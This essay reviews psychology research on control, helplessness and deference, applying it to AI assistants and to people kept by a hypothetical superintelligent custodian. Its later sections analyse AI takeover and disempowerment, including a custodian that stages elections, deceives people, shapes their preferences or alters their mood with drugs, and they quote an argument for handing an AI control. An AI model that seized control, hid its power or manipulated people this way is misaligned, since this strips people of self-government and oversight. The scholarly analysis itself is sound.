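A proxy should give people a sense of agency if they chose it, can tell it what to do and can dismiss it. The evidence for these conditions is indirect. The envelope experiments support the condition about choice, because an empty choice did not make students feel in control. Glass and Singer's stop button helped people who hardly ever pressed it, which supports the condition about dismissal. Support for the condition about instructions is weaker, since Schulz's small experiment found no clear benefit from letting residents set the times of their visits.

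Being able to instruct a proxy is also different from being able to dismiss it. Bandura separates control over outcomes from control over the social systems that determine them. A child can get a bedtime story by asking for one but cannot replace her parents. Voters can together replace a government, but a single voter can hardly get it to do anything in particular.

As people lose skill, their power to dismiss a proxy becomes less useful. A firm that has closed its accounts department can sack its outside accountants only if it can find others, and it may no longer employ anyone who can judge their work. People who have relied on a proxy for a long time may also be less inclined to challenge it. According to Bandura, protest against bad conditions usually comes from people who are better educated, believe more strongly that they can influence events, and have already had some success, rather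 than from the most hopeless. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people need some experience of control to demand more of it.

### Sharing in someone else's power

People can also feel stronger because of a powerful person they cannot influence. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) called this vicarious control. Their examples include a child who boasts that her father is stronger than another child's, a cult member who lives through the leader, and the millions of Americans who felt proud when their ice hockey team won at the 1980 Olympics, although nothing they did affected the result (a ΔP of zero). Unlike people using proxy control, who want a powerful agent to get something for them, people seeking vicarious control want the connection itself and may have to submit to get it.

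Vicarious control is one of four kinds of what Rothbaum and colleagues call secondary control, in which people adjust themselves to the world instead of changing it. The others are predictive control, in which people expect little so that they will not be disappointed; illusory control, in which they put their faith in luck; and interpretive control, in which they look for meaning in events they cannot change. Rothbaum and colleagues argue that people value control too much to give up on it often. In their view, people who fail to change the world usually try to fit in with it, and psychologists mistake this for helplessness. They admit that the evidence that people try to change the world first is far from clear, and they suspect that people often go back and forth between the two.

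Their evidence for vicarious control comes from studies of other things. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1963) found that children imitated an adult who controlled the rewards more than an adult who competed for them. Children might do this to please the adult with the rewards. But in a 1967 study by Hetherington and Frankie, children copied their dominant parent's taste in pictures even though it was clear that their parents would never find out. This suggests that the children weren't only after a reward, but copying someone's taste is very different from feeling that one shares their power.

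In another study, people wearing robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan gave a stranger stronger electric shocks, and people wearing robes like a nurse's uniform gave weaker ones. Rothbaum and colleagues see this as a sign that people who lose themselves in a group want to share its power. The study is more direct evidence that people take cues from their clothes. Rothbaum and colleagues concede that the evidence for this kind of control is mostly indirect, and call for studies that ask people whether they feel it.

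They also draw on Erich Fromm's *Escape from Freedom* (1941), which is more pessimistic. Fromm thought people submit to leaders, nations or gods because they feel alone and powerless. Submission relieves the feeling for a while but makes them more dependent, so they become more afraid of being powerless and submit further. Bandura describes a similar cycle driven by a lack of skill rather than by fear.

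### Control or acceptance

It is doubtful whether secondary control is control. Rothbaum and colleagues write that people seek meaning in uncontrollable events in order to accept them, and acceptance seems a better name for that. If someone who has accepted that their actions make no difference to an outcome (ΔP = 0) counts as having control, the word no longer distinguishes people who can change something from people who can't. The theory also becomes hard to refute, because giving up can count as seeking secondary control, just as fighting counts as seeking primary control.

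Rothbaum and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that some passive people have given up, but argue that others are passive for a purpose, and that this should show in how they react to success. People who expect to fail often refuse to see themselves as successful. Maracek and Mettee (1972) predicted that such people would accept a success they could put down to luck, because luck gives them no reason to raise their hopes, and the results supported this. Someone who had merely given up would have no need to accept some successes and reject others.

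This is evidence that people protect themselves from disappointment, but they do so by controlling their own feelings rather than the outcome. Bryant found that people judge their ability to control feelings separately from their ability to control outcomes, so it is reasonable to treat secondary control as real control over feelings. It can make a person feel better without giving them any more say in what happens.

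People who do not expect to control events may also cope better when they have no control for a long time. Pittman and Pittman (1979) gave people problems with feedback unrelated to their answers. People with an external locus of control did worse than people with an internal one after either no rounds or 20 rounds, but better after 60. Rothbaum and colleagues think that external people feel at home in situations governed by chance. Internal people may also have had more to lose.

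### God and the government

Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in *God and the Government* (2008) that people who feel less in control compensate by putting more faith in powerful institutions, which they called compensatory control. They reported that people reminded of their lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God and supported their government more.

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment on God. Half the participants wrote about a recent good event they had fully controlled, and half about one they had not controlled at all. They then rated how likely it was that God, or something like God, controls events in the universe. Those who had recalled an event outside their control gave higher ratings. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller,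 which suggests that people were looking for someone in charge and not just for comfort.

The groups had only nine people each. Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated that an experiment of that size had at most a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in this field. Seven later studies included a similar test, mostly with small samples. Only one gave strong evidence for the effect, and one gave moderate evidence against it.

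Hoogeveen and colleagues, with Kay himself on the team, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They published their plan in advance. The table gives the average belief in a controlling God on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Recalled an event they controlled | Recalled an event they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

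The results in the Netherlands were about five times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. In the United States, they were 11 times as likely. The task, writing a few lines about a pleasant surprise, may be too weak to change how people feel about their lives, let alone their religion. If so, the original result was probably luck, because the original experiment used the same task.

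Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, while the Dutch showed no such link. Perhaps Americans turn to God for the security that the Dutch get from a welfare state. The belief may also come first, since someone who thinks God plans everything has a reason to say they are not in control.

The replication did not test support for government, so that part of the theory is still open. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) reports further research by Kay and others in which people turned to the government when their faith in God was shaken, and vice versa. If that finding holds, people care more about having someone in charge than about who it is.

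In a broader version of the theory, people who lack control look for any kind of order, including patterns that aren't there. Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015) combined 55 studies in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* and found a moderate correlation of 0.25 between reduced control and this search for order. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, a reanalysis that allowed for unpublished failures lowered the figure to about 0.19.

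Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), again including Kay, explain why order might help. People can act effectively only in a predictable world, so when they lose control they first reassure themselves that the world is predictable and then try to regain control. On this view, faith in a powerful institution is a step towards acting for oneself and not a replacement for it. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether such faith would keep comforting people who could never go on to act for themselves. The experiments don't answer this either, because they measured what people believed and not whether those beliefs made them feel better.

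### Asking an AI assistant what to do

AI assistants are a new kind of proxy, and they follow instructions more readily than most. The user picks the assistant, types every instruction and can close the window at any time, so all three conditions for a sense of agency seem to hold, even though some users ask the assistant to tell them what to do.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations. The AI severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the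 time, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe cases of handing over moral judgments and of handing over personal decisions each made up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

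In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to. The assistant wrote full messages, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users apparently sent the messages with few or no changes. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. These users were still giving the assistant instructions, but by asking it to tell them what to say or do, they handed over the decision that an instruction normally expresses.

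Some users treated the assistant as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor, but sometimes as a master whose permission they needed. These data are less reliable because some of the conversations were role play and the classifier also picked up users who made the assistant call *them* master. Still, the more users treated the assistant as an authority, the more often the conversation showed signs of actual harm.

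Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regretting it. Some of these users had sent messages the assistant wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". Researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018 per cent of all conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the assistant.

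The ratings fit Bandura's view that people are glad to be rid of the burdens of control. They don't show that users liked being told what to do, since users rated whole conversations and may have liked something else about them. People who choose to give ratings may also differ from other users. Potentially harmful exchanges became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the assistant, its users or the kind of user who gives ratings had changed.

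Sharma and colleagues disagree with Bandura about what counts as a loss. They object to losing a skill only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, and they do not object to deference in itself. Their example of an acceptable loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable as long as the GPS works. Bandura is concerned about what happens to people when their proxy fails or turns against them, and Sharma and colleagues cannot show this because they studied single conversations.

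An assistant can also be designed to hand decisions back to the user. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six kinds of behaviour they thought would support users' agency, such as asking what the user wants and declining to make major life decisions for them. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between companies. In one test, a simulated student wanted help working out a statistics problem without being given the answer. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, explained the answer anyway and scored 0 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, suggested a small experiment the student could try and scored 10.

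The models at first always left life decisions to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues made the test harder by having the simulated users argue that the model should decide, for example because they were under stress. People under stress may well be the ones who most want someone else to decide. Refusing them protects their control over the decision but overrides their choice to give that control away.

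## What the cases predict for people kept by a superintelligent custodian

People could not dismiss an AI custodian the way they can close an AI assistant's window. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined something like this in 1970. He said that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should not want this position, however kind the owner, but that leaves open whether they would be happy in it.

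### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build good daily lives, for example by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. These can occur separately. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy in which people have no say.

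An AI custodian disenfranchises everyone completely, because nothing that any person, government or crowd can do changes the probability of any outcome for humanity's future (ΔP is zero). People could have a lot of control over their daily lives or none, depending on whether the custodian lets them choose their homes, work and meals or chooses for them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Custody is an extreme form of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think it could come about without any seizure of power, as firms and governments replace people with AI one task at a time, and that economic growth could hide the change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate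 Humanity?*, add that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. The predictions below assume that people have lost every such way.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, someone who will get lunch whatever he does has no control over lunch, and the formula for ΔP gives the same result. But the definition also covers choosing the goal, which the formula leaves out.

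A superintelligence might have little reason to interfere much with people. Bales points out that a sufficiently capable system would gain hardly anything from human labour and face hardly any threat from people. It might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies away from them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists a benevolent dictator and a zookeeper among its scenarios, and suggests that keeping people well would take almost none of such a system's resources. None of this makes custody likely, because Bales considers the arguments for a radical AI takeover speculative, and a system that could easily care for people might still not do so.

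### The cases side by side

Each row of the table describes subjects who lacked control, including some who believed they had it.

| Subjects without control | Outcomes | Duration | Did they know? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seligman and Maier's yoked dogs | Bad (shocks) | One session | They stopped trying | Six of eight hardly ever escaped the next day |
| Stroebel's monkeys, after losing their lever | No further shocks or noise | Unclear | Yes, the lever was in view | Frantic, then weak and listless |
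| Mineka's yoked infant monkeys | Good (food and treats) | Several months | They had never had control | More timid than monkeys with control, but mostly no worse than caged ones |
| Hiroto and Seligman's students | Bad (noise, failure) | One session | They suspected it | Worse at later tasks |
| Curtis's students with a light gun | Good (hits) or bad (misses) | One session | No | Worse at anagrams, but no change in mood |
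| Glass and Singer's participants without a stop button | Bad (noise) | One session | Yes | More mistakes and less persistence afterwards |
| Geer's participants, who thought speed shortened their shocks | Bad, but improving | One session | No | Calmer than people without this belief |
| Participants in Mainz with useless keys | Bad (shocks and noise) | About ten minutes | About half felt little control | Those who felt little control felt more helpless |
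| Hamden residents in the staff's care | Mostly good | Up to 18 months | Yes | Less happy and active; the difference in deaths may be chance |
| Avorn and Langer's residents with a helper | Good (a finished puzzle) | A few sessions | Probably | Worse at the puzzle on their own |
| Schulz's residents, after the visits ended | A good thing stopped | Two months of visits, years of follow-up | Yes | Declined, but the groups were tiny |
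| Workers with little say in their jobs | Mixed | Years | Mostly | More heart disease, partly because they were poorer |

In most of these cases, subjects who had control did better on at least one measure than similar subjects who didn't. The harm to those without control usually appeared later, when they had to learn something, persist at a task or cope with something new.

The cases conflict over whether a lack of control harms people who don't notice it. Neither Curtis's students nor Geer's participants noticed, but the students did worse, while Geer's participants were calmer because they believed they had control. Both results make sense if belief determines how people feel at the time, while false feedback interferes with their learning even when they don't suspect it. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, people who wrongly think they have control could be calm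 and still gradually become less competent.

The cases also disagree about how much harm there is when nothing unpleasant happens. Infant monkeys that got treats without having to do anything were only somewhat timid, while adult monkeys that lost a lever they no longer needed deteriorated badly. This may be because only the adults had ever had control. But Stroebel's study of the adults had no comparison group, so the contrast relies heavily on one strange result.

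### How well the results transfer

The most dramatic results come from animals in pain. The revised theory of helplessness applies only to unpleasant events, and a competent custodian would prevent most of them. The shuttle-box experiments on dogs are therefore a poor guide to how people would fare in comfortable homes.

Other differences could make custody worse than the experiments. A student whose button does nothing still decides what to have for dinner, whereas a custodian could take over every decision. Such a custodian would be what Abramson and colleagues call a stable and global cause of lost control, and their theory predicts that people would become passive in every part of life and stay that way. Students also know that the experiment will end. If resistance depends on hope, as Wortman and Brehm thought, short experiments may show more struggle and less resignation than a permanent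 loss would produce.

People might get used to custody within a year, or its effects might build up over decades. We can't tell which from these studies, because the longest experiments on people lasted months and the surveys that covered decades followed workers who could resign.

Psychologists have also mostly studied people who lacked control while someone nearby had it, such as a nurse, a manager or an experimenter. Under a custodian, everyone would be in the same position, so lacking control should hurt their self-esteem less.

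### People who already live without having to work

Some people already live comfortably for years on what others provide. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed research on several such groups to find out how people might fare if AI did most of the work. (They work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, and chose the studies by judgment rather than by a fixed procedure.)

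People who retire by choice generally report high wellbeing, although they risk some mental decline and may lose a little of their sense of purpose. People who lose their jobs against their will become less satisfied with their lives and less healthy, though their day-to-day mood often stays about the same. When unemployed people reach retirement age and are no longer expected to work, they can become happier without any change in their income or routine.

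This is better evidence about comfort than any laboratory experiment, because it covers years of ordinary life. It is weaker evidence about control, because retired people can vote, move house and take a part-time job, and most lottery winners keep working even after large wins. Spouses who depend on a partner's income are closer to people under a custodian, although people under a custodian could not leave at all. Chan and colleagues report that these spouses' wellbeing depends mainly on whether the arrangement suits them, but that financial dependence can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship.

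### Open custody with daily choices

Suppose the custodian tells people the truth and lets them run their everyday lives, including whom they marry, what they study and how they spend the day. They cannot change who is in charge or where civilisation is heading. Most people would probably be in reasonably good spirits and go on functioning. The studies of retired people support this moderately well, and the care home experiments, where small choices seemed to make residents happier, support it weakly.

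The strongest reason to expect this is that most people already have almost no influence over large events and live well anyway. Suppose that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election. (The figure is invented, but the true one is usually tiny.) For a single voter,

$$\Delta P = P(\text{party wins} \mid \text{votes}) - P(\text{party wins} \mid \text{stays at home}) = 0.0000001$$

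Losing so little control should hardly change anyone's mood. Chin and colleagues cite a similar argument about humanity as a whole, that people cannot lose control to AI because they never had it.

As a group, however, people do have control. Ten million voters acting together can remove a government, but they could not remove a custodian. People also benefit from influence they never exercise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which protects even people who take no interest in politics. A custodian would need none of these, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on its own motives. This objection is about how secure people would be, which would affect their mood only if they worried about it.

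Sparrow expects that people kept by a superintelligent custodian would worry. He thinks that living at someone else's mercy is psychologically demanding, makes plans harder to form, and gives people a reason to pander to whoever is in charge, as dogs and cats do. He offers no measurements, but compares these people to the many employees and women whom someone else can interfere with at will. The minimax hypothesis, that people feel safe when they have a dependable limit on how bad things can get, suggests instead that a custodian they trusted might reassure them more than their own efforts do. Many religious believers already think that a being with total power over them watches over their lives, and find it comforting. Mood would therefore depend heavily on trust, and pandering would be useful only if the custodian's care depended on how people behaved.

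For daily choices to be real, the custodian must also let them go wrong. Say that a gardener gets tomatoes nine times out of ten if she waters her plants and one time in ten if she neglects them:

$$\Delta P = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

If the custodian quietly waters any plants that she neglects, she gets more tomatoes and loses all control over whether she gets them:

$$\Delta P = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0$$

If a custodian prevented every bad harvest, failed exam and unhappy marriage, people's choices would make no difference. The envelope experiments suggest that people would not be satisfied once they noticed this. The custodian could prevent disasters and still leave people plenty of control, but not if it also prevented every disappointment.

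### Open custody without daily choices

If the custodian also ran everyday life, people would probably lose skills and initiative, even if it chose their meals, company and occupations well. The best-supported prediction is that they would be slower to learn when their actions affected outcomes again. Free rewards had this effect in pigeons, rats and people, although many of the human experiments involved false feedback. The residents who had help with a jigsaw puzzle got worse at it, although they could already do it without help.

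It is less certain that people under such a custodian would be unhappy. In Hamden and Ohio, residents who heard that the staff were responsible for them became at most slightly less happy. No subjects in the experiments with food or praise despaired as Stroebel's monkeys did, but those experiments never took everything away from them.

The prediction for health is weaker still. The Swedish figures suggest that undemanding jobs with little control do some harm, but poverty or smoking might explain the result. Even if a lack of control does cause disease, a superintelligence might cure it.

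The custodian could lessen the effects by keeping to a timetable, since knowing when a visitor would come seemed to help Schulz's residents even when they had not chosen the time. Treating everyone alike should also help, because people who saw others running their own lives would risk personal helplessness.

Passivity might not matter to people who never needed to do anything. The "lazy" pigeons got as much food as the industrious ones. But if the custodian failed, people would be in great danger, because they would have to relearn farming and medicine just when they had become slow to learn. Some people also value being able to do things even when they don't have to, which may be why some lottery winners keep their jobs.

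### Custody behind a staged appearance of control

A custodian could also hide its power. Elections, parliaments and scientific institutes would carry on, and people would believe they were running the world. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which nobody sets out to deceive anyone. People still vote and politicians still sign laws, but AI systems write the laws and carry them out, and the important decisions no longer depend on the voters.

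If people kept control of their daily lives and the custodian staged only the large decisions, they would probably feel much as people do now. The argument about the unused stop button strongly supports this, but only while nobody finds out that those decisions are staged. The shock experiments support it weakly, because they lasted minutes and found no consistent benefit to mood.

Staging control over daily life would be much harder. If a man who tries to bake bread gets bread when he does it properly, and only then, he has real control over the bread. His control is an illusion only if the result does not depend on what he does, and the custodian would then have to fake the results of his actions all day. Curtis's experiment suggests that this would harm his learning without his knowing why. Faking the results is also pointless if the aim is to keep people content, since the custodian loses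 nothing by letting them bake. A sensible deceiver would save the illusion for slow, distant outcomes that nobody can check alone, such as the effects of economic policy.

### People who remember control and people born later

Reactance theory predicts that the first generation, who would lose freedoms they once had, would be angry and try to get them back, at least while they thought they might succeed. Once they were sure they could not, many might come to approve of the arrangement, as people did with unavoidable speed limits. Nobody has tested this for anything as large as losing a government.

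People's wellbeing would probably depend heavily on how custody began. Chan and colleagues found that people who choose to leave work have much better wellbeing than those who lose it involuntarily. People who voted to hand power to a custodian might therefore feel better than people whose power it seized. The belief that adults ought to earn their living would also outlast the need to do so, which could make people who don't work feel ashamed during the first decades.

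Having had control earlier might help this generation, as it helped rats, or it might leave them with years of futile resistance. Stroebel's monkeys had also had control earlier, and they did not stay well.

People born later would not remember having control, so they should feel little reactance unless their parents' stories convinced them that the lost freedoms were rightly theirs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many past cultures would have found the modern Western attachment to individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, so the first generation's grandchildren might well find it odd too.

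The danger for people born under a custodian is that they would never have practised control. The best evidence that this matters is that infant monkeys that had worked for their treats were bolder than those that had not. This evidence is moderate at best because the groups were few and small. Children who grew up making real choices under an open custodian would probably resemble the bolder monkeys, even if they could never influence the custodian. Children without such choices would probably be more timid, but the difference would not show because there would be no bolder people around them for comparison.

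People under a custodian might also be content because they had never known anything else. A lack of complaints could mean that custody suited them or, as Bandura's account of protest suggests, that they had never had enough control to demand more.

### Whether a perfect illusion could last

No evidence bears directly on whether a superintelligence could hide its power for good, but some arithmetic shows how reliable it would have to be. Suppose that eight billion people live under hidden custody for a century and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of discovering the truth in a given year. To keep the chance of even one discovery below one per cent,

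$$p < \frac{0.01}{8\,000\,000\,000 \times 100} \approx 0.0000000000000125$$

or about one in 80 trillion. No human conspiracy comes anywhere near this.

The calculation overstates the custodian's risk of exposure, though, because one person's discovery need not become public knowledge. Some people already believe that secret powers run the world, and their neighbours mostly ignore them. The custodian could allow a few correct conspiracy theories to circulate among thousands of false ones. It could also learn from each discovery and make the next less likely. On the other hand, discoveries are not independent, because thousands of engineers can confirm a flaw that one of them finds. Scientists are also trained to look for this sort of mismatch between what ought to happen and what does.

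The illusion would last longer if the custodian counted every vote honestly but shaped what people wanted before they voted, because there would be no false count to uncover. Bales mentions AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly by influencing people's beliefs and preferences. He does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar problems. The voters' ΔP as a group would be above zero, because different votes would have produced a different result. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they would still have lost control if they no longer set their own goals. But every society shapes what its members want, so it would be hard to say when influence became control.

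As with the dummy stop buttons, nobody knows how people would react to learning the truth. The first generation would probably react most strongly, since they would lose their freedom and their trust in the custodian at the same time. They could no longer rely on anything it told them, including that it meant well, though decades of good treatment would be some evidence that it did. People who saw that they could do nothing about the deception might eventually accept it, but they would know that the custodian was willing to deceive them for their own good.

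### Why a good mood would not settle the matter

People can be wronged without feeling it, so something could have gone wrong even if the illusion held and everyone was cheerful. A person who thinks that only experience matters would disagree. But a woman whose husband secretly reads her letters for 40 years may have a happy marriage and still have a complaint that she would make if she knew.

Sparrow's complaint applies even to a kind and honest custodian. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. People must be able to contest and check such power, and nobody can check a superintelligence, so on this view its custody is domination. Bales argues that power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players'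 consent and for their benefit. An open custodian whom people had freely chosen might resemble the coach at first, but people could not leave it as players can leave a team.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, that an AI with the right values could handle hard problems better, and that refusing to give it control could be a grave mistake. If a custodian prevented wars and plagues, the loss of freedom might be worth it. The reply also suggests that such an AI could increase people's effective control. This is true if the AI does what they ask and they can stop it, but once they cannot stop it, they no longer control the outcome, even if it is good.

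Hidden custody adds a separate wrong, because everyone would be mistaken about who governs them. They could not decide whether to accept the custodian, resist it or prepare their children for it. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, whatever else they can do.

Mood would also be unreliable evidence because the custodian could change it directly. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* suggests that a superintelligence could easily design drugs to improve people's mood. If it could make people cheerful under any of these arrangements, their cheerfulness would not show which arrangement was good for them. Asking them would help only if they knew the truth and could refuse. The first generation could be asked before custody began, and might even agree to forget that they had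 agreed. Their children could not give that consent, and nobody would ask them if the custodian were hidden.
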